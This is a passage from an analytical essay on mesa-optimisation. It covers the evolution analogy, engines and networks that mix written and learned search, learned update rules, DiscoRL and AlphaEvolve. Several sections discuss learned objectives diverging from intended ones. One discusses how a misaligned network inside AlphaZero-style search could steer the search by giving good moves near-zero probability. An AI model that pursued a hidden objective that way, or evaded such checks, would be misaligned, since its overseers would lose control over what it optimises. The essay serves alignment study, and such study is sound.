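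Many people want children, but the book's online supplement argues in *A lot of people want kids* that this is different from wanting to spread their genes. People compete much harder for promotions than for chances to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that makes a child immune to disease, with no harmful side effects, by replacing all of the child's DNA with other molecular machinery. They expect most parents would eventually accept it, which would show that parents care about their children and not about their genes.

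Soares makes the point more sharply in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* by imagining an offer to kill you and use your atoms to build something that promotes your genes as effectively as possible. A real fitness maximiser would consider this close to the best offer imaginable, but almost everybody would refuse it. A commenter added that in the late 1980s evolutionary psychologists stopped describing human decisions as fitness maximisation and instead described separate adaptations for things like food, mates and relatives.

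Soares also accepts that natural selection "isn't really an optimizer" and cannot want anything, but says this doesn't improve the situation. Even if evolution could tell people to stick to their genes, they would not care, and an AI might regard human wishes in the same way. This is a reasonable account of how an agent treats the process that made it, but it doesn't support calling humans mesa-optimisers, because without a base optimiser there is no base objective for them to be misaligned with.

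*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post criticising the book's argument, objects to the DNA example on the grounds that selection spreads heritable traits, and DNA matters only because it carries them. If DNA mattered in itself, organisms would gain by packing spare copies of their genome into every cell, which would take few resources, but they generally don't. The post also considers humans partly aligned with evolution, because most people want there to be future people who resemble them. Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify whether the new machinery would pass the parents' traits on to their grandchildren, and whether the objection succeeds depends on this. If it did, selection would go on as before. If it didn't, parents who accepted it would be ending the inheritance of their traits for the sake of their children's health, which is the indifference the example was meant to reveal.

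The post also argues that it was nearly impossible for evolution to specify an abstract goal through genes so that the goal would develop reliably in every adult. Hubinger and colleagues had made the related point that early humans could not have discovered from experience that DNA existed, so caring about it would have required an innate model of it. This explains why nobody is born wanting to spread their alleles, but not why people aren't obsessed with having as many grandchildren as possible, since everyone already knew what grandchildren were.

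Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the genome can carry only limited information. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* puts its capacity at around 750 megabytes, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly. But they see this difference as a reason for pessimism. Looking friendly helped our ancestors to survive, they argue, and with so little room in the genome, the simplest way to make people look friendly was to make them actually friendly. Gradient descent has room for a huge number of separate patterns of behaviour, so it depends less on that shortcut. Their critics think the same difference makes it easier to give an AI the intended goal. Both could be right, because the capacity to instil a goal precisely would also allow gradient descent to produce a precise imitation of it.

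*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, another response to the book, proposes that training a model for a task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. A breeder applies a criterion they have in mind, so breeding clearly has a represented objective. The breeder can also notice an unwanted trait and change what they select for. But they choose among animals by what they can observe, and a dog bred for obedience may care about something else, such as food.

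*The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts one version of the argument, that a process can select things by a criterion and produce something with different goals. This version is close to the "existence proof" in the 2019 footnote. It requires that people have goals and that selection favoured something else, and it would hold even if neither evolution nor the human brain met the definition of an optimiser.

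## Systems that are partly written and partly learned

People wrote both the search and the objective of the classical chess engine, while training produced both in the Sokoban network. In many strong game-playing programs, people wrote the search, but training produced the scores that the search is designed to maximise. Calling a system "hand-written" therefore leaves unclear whether people wrote the search, the objective or both.

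The answers can combine in four ways, and the least familiar is a learned search that optimises a written objective. Hubinger and colleagues cite work by Andrychowicz and colleagues as evidence that recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, can learn optimisation algorithms. In that work, a recurrent network replaces the update rule of gradient descent. People choose a loss, and the network receives the gradient of that loss and outputs a change to the parameters of another network.

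| | People supplied the objective | Training supplied the objective |
|---|---|---|
| **People supplied the search** | Stockfish with its classical evaluation function | AlphaZero |
| **Training supplied the search** | The learned update rule of Andrychowicz and colleagues | The small transformers that learned gradient descent |

In the bottom-left cell, people choose the loss, but they cannot guarantee that a learned rule will lower it. Training rewarded the rule for lowering particular losses, and the rule might do badly on a loss very different from those.

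### A written search over a learned evaluation

AlphaZero plays chess, shogi and Go with a single algorithm. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), earlier chess programs were so closely tuned to chess that adapting them to another problem took significant human effort. AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained without human games in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a value v, which estimates who will win.

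People wrote the tree search that uses these outputs. It explores many lines of play from the current position, and at each step it follows the move with the highest total of

$$Q(s,a) + U(s,a), \qquad U(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

P is the probability that the network gave to move a in position s, N is the number of times the search has tried that move, and Q is the average of the network's values for the positions that the move led to. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search updates Q for every move in that line.

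Suppose there are two untried moves with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and the constant of proportionality is 1. The search tries the first move, and the network values the resulting position at −0.3 for the player. The first move's total is now −0.3 + 0.6/2 = 0, which is below the second move's 0.2, so the search tries that move next. The network alone would have played the first move.

The program plays against itself, and gradient descent then adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower

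$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), **p** is the network's list of move probabilities, and **π** is the list the search produces, based on how often it tried each move. The last term discourages large parameters. The network therefore learns to predict the winner and to imitate the search. A better network makes the search stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate. Gradient descent is still the base optimiser, but its base objective now depends partly on the output of a hand-written optimiser, the search.

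Silver and colleagues measured how much search contributes to AlphaGo Zero's playing strength. They trained their largest network for about 40 days on 29 million games. With five seconds of search per move, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, always playing the move it rated most probable, had a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that used search and beat the European champion in 2015. By the usual Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. These ratings are for AlphaGo Zero playing Go, so they show only roughly how much search adds to AlphaZero's strength in chess.

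Stockfish reached the same cell of the table from the other direction. It began with a classical evaluation function, which experts built from chess concepts and tuned on Fishtest. In August 2020, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced an alternative, a neural network that scores positions for the same tree search. Developers trained it on millions of positions, using evaluations from moderate-depth searches. They removed the handcrafted function in Stockfish 16.1. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, they trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all of which a strong Leela network had rescored. The objective of Stockfish's search therefore now comes partly from another program's network.

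When the engine that counted material took a rook instead of giving checkmate, a programmer could find the faulty line and correct it. The equivalent fault in AlphaZero would be a type of position that v rates too highly, and no line of code contains it. This fault would also be hard to classify. A wrong value looks like a lack of skill because v forecasts the result, but it is also an objective that differs from winning because the search uses v to choose moves.

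A search can make such faults matter more, because it selects for high scores, including mistaken ones. If the network badly overrates one position in 1,000, a player who compares 30 positions has about a 3% chance of encountering one, while a search through 10,000 positions will encounter about ten. The search can partly correct for this by continuing past an overrated position and averaging in the values of the positions that follow. This works if the network evaluates the later positions correctly, but not if it makes the same mistake about all of them.

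### Planning inside the network

AlphaZero's network still plays Go or chess without the search, but in TreeQN the tree search is part of the network. TreeQN estimates each action's long-term reward, or Q-value, by searching a tree of possible futures, which it represents in a learned internal code (a latent representation). Universal Planning Networks also have a built-in optimiser, but it is gradient descent, with software calculating the gradients automatically.

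TreeQN is an optimiser "by design", but Hubinger and colleagues point out that a more ordinary agent could conceivably learn a similar algorithm. They also note that training might produce something like an entire Universal Planning Network, including its optimisation steps. Two networks could then run much the same computation but belong in different rows of the table because they acquired it in different ways.

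The rules of the game determine which position follows each of AlphaZero's moves, whereas TreeQN searches in a latent code and has to learn what its branches represent. If training scores only the final Q-values, a branch could correspond to no possible future and still help to produce the right value. The tree search would still run, but it would be misleading to say that the agent was comparing futures. When training decides what a procedure's inputs mean, programmers cannot guarantee that the procedure does the job they wrote it for.

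### A layer that solves a regression problem

Built-in optimisers have also appeared in transformers. von Oswald and colleagues designed one, the *mesa-layer*, as a further test of their theory that transformers learn to do gradient descent. If several attention layers were slowly approaching the solution to a regression problem, a layer that solved the problem outright ought to do better. The mesa-layer finds

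$$\hat{\Phi}_t = \arg\min_{\Phi} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t} \left\lVert v_{t'} - \Phi k_{t'} \right\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert \Phi \rVert^2$$

The layer turns each token into three vectors: a key k, a value v and a query q. Here, a value is a target to predict, not an estimate of who will win. The layer looks for the linear map Φ that best predicts the values so far from their keys, with a penalty on large maps, and then applies Φ to the current query.

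With single numbers in place of vectors, suppose the keys are 1 and 2, their values are 2 and 4, and the penalty is negligible. The best Φ is (2×1 + 4×2)/(1² + 2²) = 2, so a query of 3 produces 6. One step of gradient descent from zero also gives 2 if the step size is 0.2. But if the keys are 1 and 1 and the values 2 and 2, a step of that size gives 0.8, while the mesa-layer gives 2 again. The results differ because an ordinary layer has to use one step size for all sequences, and the mesa-layer doesn't need one.

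The code fixes the squared error, the linear form of the map and the method of solution. Training determines how tokens become keys, values and queries, and sets the penalty strength λ. So people wrote the search and the general form of the objective, while training determines what the layer predicts and from what.

On artificial sequences, one mesa-layer did much better than one layer of linear attention, a simplified kind of attention. Six layers of linear attention came close to matching it. The best model that von Oswald and colleagues tried had only two layers, an ordinary attention layer followed by a mesa-layer. The first layer learned to join each item to the one before it, and the mesa-layer used the resulting pairs as its regression data. Deeper ordinary transformers approached the performance of this two-layer model, which supports the team's theory. The team had only preliminary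 results for language.

The original layer had to process a sequence one item at a time, which made training slow, and it became numerically unstable if it gradually forgot old items. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) replaced the layer's solver with the conjugate gradient method, which approaches the solution in repeated steps and can work on many items at once. The new layer can also give older pairs less weight, at a rate learned in training.

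They trained language models of up to a billion parameters and compared them with models that differed only in this layer. At the largest size, MesaNet averaged 41.8% on tests of recalling information from the prompt, while the best of the other recurrent models scored 40.5% and a transformer scored 52.3%. On reasoning tests that require a longer context, MesaNet scored 45.0% and the transformer 45.5%. Like other recurrent models, MesaNet needs a fixed amount of memory however long the text is, but it does considerably more computation than the others.

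If the solver takes no steps, the layer reduces to a known form of linear attention, which provides a baseline for testing whether the optimisation helps. The models normally took 30 steps. When the researchers reduced this number equally for every problem, predictions became worse, especially late in a sequence. When they instead let the solver stop once its answer was accurate enough, it took about nine steps on average and the models did as well as with 30, so good predictions evidently depend on solving the inner problem accurately.

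### Layers that train while they run

*Test-time training* layers are a broader family. Each contains a small model with weights of its own, and the layer goes on training that model as it reads. *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (2026) separates the two kinds of learning. Ordinary training sets the starting weights, and gradient descent inside the layer then calculates a temporary change to them for each sequence. A typical inner loss is

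$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inner}} = \sum_{i} \left\lVert f_W(k_i) - v_i \right\rVert^2$$

Here f_W is the inner model with weights W, and k and v are again learned keys and values. The designers choose the type of loss and the inner model, which may be a single linear layer or a small neural network. Ordinary attention keeps every key and value, whereas this layer compresses them into the inner model's weights.

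In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) gave trained models extra inner steps. The inner loss usually fell, but the models did worse at both language and generating new views of a scene. This conflicts with the usual explanation of test-time training layers, which is that the inner model memorises which value belongs to which key, and a query then retrieves the value. If that were right, lowering the inner loss further should help.

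They also reversed the inner optimiser, so that it increased the loss instead of reducing it, and retrained the models from scratch. A language model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, improved slightly from 16.43 to 16.19, and an image classifier's accuracy rose from 79.3% to 79.6%. Replacing queries with keys also made little difference, although the layer supposedly uses queries to look things up.

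The evidence that the layer only has the form of an optimiser looks strong, but its quality varies. The extra steps were added after training, so the rest of the network had adapted to fewer. MesaNet also did worse when its solver took a different number of steps than in training, though it took fewer rather than more. Neither experiment cleanly shows how useful the inner optimisation is in itself.

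The reversal is more informative because the models had time to adapt, but for some losses it is less surprising than it sounds. The language model used an inner loss that falls as the inner model's output lines up with the value, essentially −v·f(k). Gradient ascent on that loss is the same as gradient descent on v·f(k), which is the original loss with v replaced by −v. The values are learned, so training can reverse their sign and recover the original procedure. Liu and colleagues give much the same explanation. On this interpretation, the layer may still be optimising something, but reading the loss in the code is not enough to tell what.

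Liu and colleagues' main theoretical result is that a wide class of these layers is equivalent to a form of linear attention, even when the inner model is a neural network with several layers. They conclude that the inner loop mixes information and does not learn in the usual sense. Von Oswald and colleagues had proved nearly the same equivalence in the other direction, by showing that a linear attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent, and they took it as evidence that attention does learn. The algebra is compatible with both conclusions. As practical evidence for theirs, Liu and colleagues report that a plain linear attention layer does almost as well as the full inner training. Their results cover only layers that match keys to values, not the newer kind trained end to end, in which the final task determines how the inner loop learns.

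### Whether "mesa" still fits

Under the glossary in the 2019 paper, TreeQN is fairly clearly a mesa-optimiser, because gradient descent searches through versions of the network and the one it finds is an optimiser. AlphaZero is harder to classify, because gradient descent finds only the network, and people then attach the search. If the learned algorithm is the network alone, the optimiser is the network plus the search, which is more than the base optimiser found.

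But every version of TreeQN that gradient descent could have found contains the tree search, so training did not select the search over anything else. This fits the remark by one of the 2019 authors excluding hard-coded search. Despite its name, the mesa-layer is not a mesa-optimiser in von Oswald and colleagues' sense. *MesaNet* states more exactly that training discovers the inner objectives "though not the optimizers themselves".

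A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* had expected that only the objective would need to be learned, and asked the 2019 authors what difference it made if the optimisation algorithm was learned too. Their answer was more about practice than definition. If people hard-code the search and the learned parts work as intended, programmers have more access to the learned objective. They can train it directly towards a goal they want, or require it to have a certain form. If the search is learned as well, they first have to find out which of the network's many parameters represent the objective.

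According to the answer, a learned objective could still be badly wrong in situations unlike those in training. The answer also grouped learned update rules like that of Andrychowicz and colleagues with hard-coded optimisation, at least for that discussion, as long as people keep track of the objective. This suggests that knowing where the objective is mattered more than whether a person wrote the search.

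Anyone can give AlphaZero's network a position, read off v, and compare it with the results of actual games. Taufeeque and colleagues had to examine the Sokoban network channel by channel to learn anything comparable. But reading v tests the objective only one position at a time and does not explain what the network is responding to, so a fault could remain in positions that nobody tried.

Programmers gain much less from a mesa-layer, because they know exactly what equation each part solves but not what that part is for. The targets are vectors that the network learned, and they need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Von Oswald and colleagues report that MesaNet's inner objectives differ widely between layers and even within one layer.

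The hybrids raise only one of the two worries that led Hubinger and colleagues to define mesa-optimisers. People built search into AlphaZero and TreeQN, so the optimisation is intended. But their objectives came from training and may differ from the intended goal. For these systems, saying which part training supplied is more informative than deciding whether they count as mesa-optimisers.

### Hard-coded search as prevention

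Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network has less need for its own search when people supply one. If so, hard-coding search might help to prevent mesa-optimisers. A commenter in an online discussion was similarly hopeful about the mesa-layer, and thought that adding an optimiser on purpose would probably prevent a dangerous one from forming by accident.

The toy model in the 2019 paper supports this only under a further assumption. If people add h bits of hard-coded search to the bits from tuning and learned search, the total for each instance becomes

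$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x + h$$

Since h does not depend on x, the same x still maximises the total. Hard-coded search therefore makes the system stronger without changing how much learned search is worthwhile.

The result is different if the task needs only a certain amount of optimisation. In the earlier example with 100 instances, tuning alone gave each of them 10 bits. If the task requires 20, training has to produce a search. If people supply 15 bits by hand, tuning and the written search together give 25, and a learned search is unnecessary. A written search should therefore work best at preventing a learned one on tasks where optimisation beyond some level brings no further benefit. Chess against strong opponents is not such a task, because looking further ahead keeps helping. The bits may also not add up, since a learned search that repeats the work of the written one contributes nothing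 new.

Leela Chess Zero, like AlphaZero, has a hand-written Monte Carlo tree search, but Jenner and colleagues found that its network has also learned to look ahead. They identified 78 attention heads that each follow the way one type of piece moves (22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks). In some positions, the network seems to use these heads to work out what a piece could do after a future move. Cruz found that the network uses similar mechanisms to look different numbers of moves ahead, which suggests that it has learned something more general than a separate method for each depth.

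Leela's training may even have encouraged this. The network has to imitate the tree search in a single pass, and often it can predict the search's result only by looking ahead itself. Training against a hand-written search in this way therefore favours networks that develop their own. Leela still does not refute the weaker claim that hard-coded search *reduces* the pressure to learn search. Testing that would require training similar networks with and without the hard-coded search and comparing how much look-ahead each developed.

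Stockfish's network is probably less likely than Leela's to contain a hidden search, although its training also uses scores that depend on looking ahead. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions per second, which leaves very little time to evaluate each one. Leela's network, by comparison, has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Stockfish's need for speed penalises running time, which should favour heuristics over learned search. The protection against a hidden search would come from keeping the learned part small and fast, which a written search makes practical, and not from the written search alone.

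If the learned part did contain an optimiser with a different objective, the written search would not necessarily keep it under control. In AlphaZero, the network influences both which moves the search examines and how it scores them. The network could keep the search from trying a good move by giving that move a very low probability. Suppose three moves have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.0001, and all the positions that follow look level. By the formula above, the search would try the first two moves about 8,000 times in total before it tried the third, and AlphaGo Zero's search explored only 1,600 lines per move during training.

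However, a hand-written search can also correct the network when the network's preference is less extreme. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's tree search on forgotten puzzles, it corrected the network in nearly all of them.

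## Optimisers written or discovered by AI systems

Some optimisers come from automated searches that people set up to find them, and language models write others as ordinary code. In both cases somebody usually wanted an optimiser, so it did not appear unnoticed in a network trained for another task. It is less clear who chose its objective and whether anyone can read it.

### Learned update rules

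Gradient descent changes each parameter by a formula that people designed. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the formula with a small recurrent network g:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_t(\nabla f(\theta_t), \phi)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters of the network in training, f for its loss and φ for the parameters of the learned rule. The rule receives the gradient for one parameter at a time, combines it with a memory of earlier gradients, and outputs a change. To find a good φ, the researchers used Adam, a hand-designed refinement of gradient descent, to lower the average, over many training problems, of

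$$w_1 f(\theta_1) + w_2 f(\theta_2) + \dots + w_T f(\theta_T)$$

This sum takes the loss after each of the T steps in a run and multiplies it by a weight w.

The main goal in "Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent" was a low loss at the end of a run, which would mean a weight of 1 on the last step's loss and 0 on all the others. But training was inefficient with only the last step to learn from, so the paper gives every step a weight of 1. The two criteria can favour different update rules. A rule with a loss of 1 at each of four steps has a total of 4, while a rule whose losses are 3, 2, 1 and 0 has a total of 6. Training would favour the first rule even though the second ends with a lower loss, which is a small failure of outer alignment.

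In *Learning to Optimize*, Li and Malik (2016) deliberately rewarded speed by treating the update rule as a policy and penalising it by the current loss at every step. On 100 new, simple problems, their rule was ahead of gradient descent at almost every step, but L-BFGS, a hand-designed method, reached slightly better final answers. Rewarding speed might have contributed to this, though Li and Malik point out that L-BFGS is known to be very good at such problems.

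In both projects, people chose the losses. The rule of Andrychowicz and colleagues receives only the gradient of the loss, not its value, so like the library search function it has no target until somebody supplies one. Supplying a target does not guarantee that the rule will minimise it well. The researchers trained a rule on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and it beat Adam and other standard methods, even when they doubled the number of units or added a layer. When they changed the function that each unit applies to its input, the rule no longer worked well, although the task and the type of loss were the same.

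### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and an update rule determines how its experience changes its parameters. People normally write the rule as equations. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel et al., 2020) explored whether an automated search could replace even basic concepts in those equations, such as value functions. A later project, published in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025), produced a rule called DiscoRL that competes with the best hand-designed ones.

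DiscoRL is a neural network, called the meta-network, that takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and determines the loss that the agent reduces. The agent also makes extra predictions to which the researchers assigned no meaning, so that the search could find a use for them.

Oh and colleagues searched over the meta-network's parameters, starting from random values. Many agents, each in its own environment, learned under the same meta-network. The researchers repeatedly estimated how a small change to the meta-network would affect the agents' performance and changed it in the direction that improved performance. They found one version of the rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games, and a second, Disco103, after adding two more collections of environments. They report that the discovered rules matched or beat the best existing ones on a number of benchmarks, including some with environments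 not used in the search. Using more environments, and more varied ones, produced better rules.

People specified the rewards and the search criterion, but nobody specified the loss that the agents reduce. The rewards affect an agent's parameters only through the meta-network, so if the meta-network did not respond to some kind of reward, the agent would not learn to seek it. This complicates the view that the base objective is still the reward and the loss is only a means to it, though that view has support from Hubinger and colleagues, who write that in reinforcement learning the base objective is generally the expected return.

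Anyone can download Disco103's parameters, but the rule they encode is hard to interpret. Oh and colleagues found that some of the extra predictions anticipate large rewards. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) still calls the update machinery an "uninspected black box", and investigates the memory that Disco103 carries from one update to the next. Luo multiplied the rewards in Catch, a very simple game, by factors from a thousandth to a thousand, and agents learned well across the whole range. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, they learned well only with factors of 1 or more, so the memory evidently helps the rule work with small rewards.

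Luo also transplanted memories between agents. An agent with tiny rewards received the memory of one whose rewards had been a million times larger. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.53 if the memory could keep changing, but only 0.02 if Luo held the memory fixed. With a memory from an agent with equally tiny rewards, it scored about 0.9 either way. The tasks are small, and the results show what the memory contributes but don't identify the algorithm. Luo had to learn about the rule by interfering with it, much as Jenner and colleagues had to with Leela's network.

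### When optimising is the assigned task

An automated search found these optimisers by comparing algorithms, so they are mesa-optimisers if the glossary of *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) is read literally. In its main text, *Risks from Learned Optimization* instead classifies them as products of meta-optimisation, because optimising was the assigned task. By that classification, Adam is the meta-optimiser in the work of Andrychowicz and colleagues, and the learned rule is a base optimiser.

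*metaTextGrad* is an even clearer case because its design names the levels. Xu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *metaTextGrad*, start with optimisers that use a language model to improve the prompts of a question-answering program. A second language model then rewrites the instructions of those optimisers and combines them. It looks for

$$M^* = \arg\max_{M} \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \mu\big(M.\text{optimize}(\mathcal{D}, \Phi)(x),\, y\big)$$

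M is an optimiser, Φ the program it improves, D a set of questions x with answers y, and μ the user's measure of success. The formula scores an optimiser by how well a program performs after the optimiser has worked on it. On four benchmarks, the resulting programs averaged 53% accuracy, compared with 47% for the best alternative. The user specifies the objective. The optimiser's instructions are in English, but reading them does not reveal how the language model will carry them out.

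| | Meta-optimiser | Base optimiser | What the base optimiser produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrychowicz and colleagues | Adam | The learned update rule | A small image classifier |
| DiscoRL | The search through meta-networks | The discovered rule | A game-playing agent |
| *metaTextGrad* | A language model that rewrites optimisers | A rewritten prompt optimiser | A question-answering program |

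A mesa-optimiser could still appear in the last column. Oh and colleagues used their discovered rule to train agents on Sokoban and other games. If one of those agents learned to plan like the network that Taufeeque and colleagues examined, it would be a mesa-optimiser, with the rule as its base optimiser.

Hubinger and colleagues cite the 2016 work both as an example of meta-optimisation and as evidence that ordinary training might produce an optimiser. The same kind of network can therefore count as meta-optimisation or mesa-optimisation, depending on why training produced it. That is a good reason to separate the cases when asking whether optimisation was intended, but a weaker one when asking what the system will optimise. For example, the DiscoRL researchers certainly intended to find an optimiser, but they did not choose the loss it gives its agents.

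### Searching through programs

A search can also work directly on program code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system at Google DeepMind that does this with language models. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that turns any candidate into one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

1. It takes a program from its database, along with others that serve as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt.
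2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluation function runs the changed program and scores it, often with easy tests first so that bad candidates fail cheaply.
4. The database stores the program and its scores. Later prompts draw on the better programs, but the database also keeps some variety.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection and the evaluation function to fitness. Unlike natural selection, AlphaEvolve calculates a score for every candidate, as a genetic algorithm does, so it clearly meets the definition of a base optimiser. The selection also matters in practice. When Novikov and colleagues gave the language model the same starting program every time, instead of earlier improvements, the results were worse on both problems they tested.

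One discovered program helps Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The program gives the machine this score:

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Borg gives the job to the machine with the highest score, though it also takes other objectives into account. Suppose a job would use half of one machine's free processing capacity and half its free memory. That machine scores −3. A second machine, on which the job would use half the free processing capacity but only a tenth of the free memory, scores −5.8. A third, on which it would use a tenth of each, scores −2.2. The formula therefore gives higher scores to machines on which a job uses both resources in equal proportion and, among those, to machines with more room.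 This helps to prevent machines from running out of memory while they still have processing capacity to spare.

Novikov and colleagues report that the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. Google DeepMind (2025) says the formula had been in use for over a year by May 2025. The engineers preferred it to a network trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and people could read, debug and predict it.

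The formula is not an optimiser, whether or not it is readable, because it only scores one machine at a time, and Borg compares the scores. AlphaEvolve did the equivalent of finding a new evaluation function for a chess engine whose search people had written. The formula is a learned algorithm in the glossary's sense, but it is not a mesa-optimiser because it does not search.

Another discovered program does search. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) the schoolbook way takes 64 multiplications, and since 1969 the best general method of its type had taken 49. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a standard gradient-based program that looks for faster methods. After 15 rounds of changes, the program found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. AlphaEvolve had changed both the search procedure and the loss it lowers. The new loss penalises large values and values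 far from whole or half numbers, which suits an evaluation that rounds the values before checking them.

Here the evaluation function rewards few multiplications, while the program lowers a loss made up of other terms. The two are related in most respects as a base objective is to a mesa-objective, and no person wrote the loss. But the loss is a few dozen lines of commented code, so a mathematician can compare it directly with the evaluation function. The program is a mesa-optimiser under the glossary's definitions, but a product of meta-optimisation under the main text, because its assigned task was to search and the starting program already did so. The code's readability doesn't change either classification, though it should make people much less worried.

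For the same mathematical problem, AlphaEvolve's users can ask for a function that builds the answer directly or for a program that searches for it. Novikov and colleagues used the second approach for many problems, giving each program a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. If a user asked only for a function that builds an answer and AlphaEvolve put a search inside it, that would be much closer to what Hubinger and colleagues meant by mesa-optimisation.

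The loop can also remove the need for a search. Engineers who train Google's Gemini models have to divide large matrix multiplications into blocks, and they can choose the block sizes by searching again for each new input shape. AlphaEvolve found a rule that picks the sizes for any shape. The rule made these calculations 23% faster on average than an expert's rule had, and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, it improved the training process for its own successors, but the rule it found is a heuristic, not an optimiser.

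Other teams have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which is open source, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses language models to search for reinforcement-learning algorithms, the same problem DiscoRL addressed. Across 17 tasks, its median improvement over its own version of SAC, a standard hand-designed algorithm, was 39.8%. Some of the individual gains are too small to be strong evidence of improvement. On one task the average return rose from 3,733 to 3,786, but the reported spread was more than ±500 for both figures.

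In all of these systems, somebody has to define what counts as better. This is the problem of outer alignment, and it can be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding out by trial and error which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had left out only when they saw the results.

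### A language model that writes an optimiser on request

Language models write most of their code without such a loop. Suppose a hospital ward manager asks a model for a program that draws up nurses' shifts. The manager wants to grant as many requests for days off as possible without anyone working more than five nights in a row. The model writes a program that starts with a random rota, swaps shifts, and keeps any swap that lowers a penalty. This program is an optimiser, and it has three possible base optimisers: the model, the training that produced the model, and the manager.

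The model is the most natural candidate, since it produced the code, but a base optimiser has to search through algorithms. If the model writes several versions, runs them on last month's rota and keeps the best, the model and its tests together carry out that search, as AlphaEvolve does. If it writes one version straight through, it may be more like the programmer who copies a formula from a textbook. It could compare alternatives internally as it writes, but the studies of chess and Sokoban networks give little indication of whether it does. A capable model that decides to write an optimiser is also close to the intelligent agent that Hubinger and colleagues generally set aside.

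Training searched through algorithms, but those algorithms were versions of the model. Training probably never compared two programs for this ward's shifts. Knowing the training objective also tells us little about the program's objective. If the manager had asked for the most expensive rota instead of the fairest, the same trained model could have written a program to find it. If training counted as the base optimiser, every program the model writes would be a product of the same base objective, whatever the program is for.

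The manager had the intended goal but may not have searched among algorithms at all, for example if they accepted the first program that ran. A manager who rejects three programs after looking at their rotas and keeps the fourth has done a little selecting, though the model proposed all four.

So the best candidate for the base optimiser is whichever part of the arrangement compared programs. Sometimes no part did. If so, the shift program is an optimiser without a base optimiser, which means it isn't a mesa-optimiser, even though no person wrote it.

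The objective also has a mixed origin. The manager described it in words, and the model turned the words into numbers. Suppose the model sets a penalty of 10 for each nurse who works a sixth night in a row and 1 for each refused request. The program will then give one nurse a sixth night if that allows it to grant 11 more requests, even though the manager meant the limit as a strict rule. Anyone who knows some programming could quickly find the two penalties in the code, but the manager might never open the file.

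AI-written code is now common, at least at one AI company. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is Anthropic's own and covers code of every kind, most of which presumably does no optimisation. It also doesn't measure how closely people read the code before accepting it. This matters because a programmer who writes an evaluation function by hand has thought about what it counts, but when a model writes one, nobody has done so unless someone checks the code.

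## Whether the concept survives if every engineered optimiser counts

The program that draws up nurses' shifts comes at the end of a long line of makers. A language model wrote it, gradient descent produced the model, people wrote the code for gradient descent, and evolution produced the people. If an optimiser becomes a mesa-optimiser whenever another optimiser is somewhere behind it, nearly every optimiser in this line qualifies, including gradient descent, the standard example of a base optimiser. This suggests an argument that the word is trivial:

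1. People, or systems that people built, produce every engineered optimiser.
2. People are optimisers, and evolution, another optimiser, produced them.
3. A mesa-optimiser is an optimiser that another optimiser produced.

If every engineered optimiser counts as a mesa-optimiser, then every person does too. Only evolution is left out, so the term "mesa-optimiser" adds hardly anything to "optimiser".

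Popular definitions support the third premise. *Mesa-Optimization*, a post for beginners on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a mesa-optimiser as an optimiser produced by another optimiser, such as gradient descent or evolution. The glossary of Hubinger and colleagues is narrower, because it requires the base optimiser to search through algorithms. A programmer who copies a tree search from a textbook hasn't done such a search. On a strict reading, evolution isn't an optimiser either. So the argument doesn't show that *every* engineered optimiser qualifies. But developers compare versions of most programs they care about, so many would still qualify, and the complaint would be almost as strong.

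### Whether the relation passes along the chain

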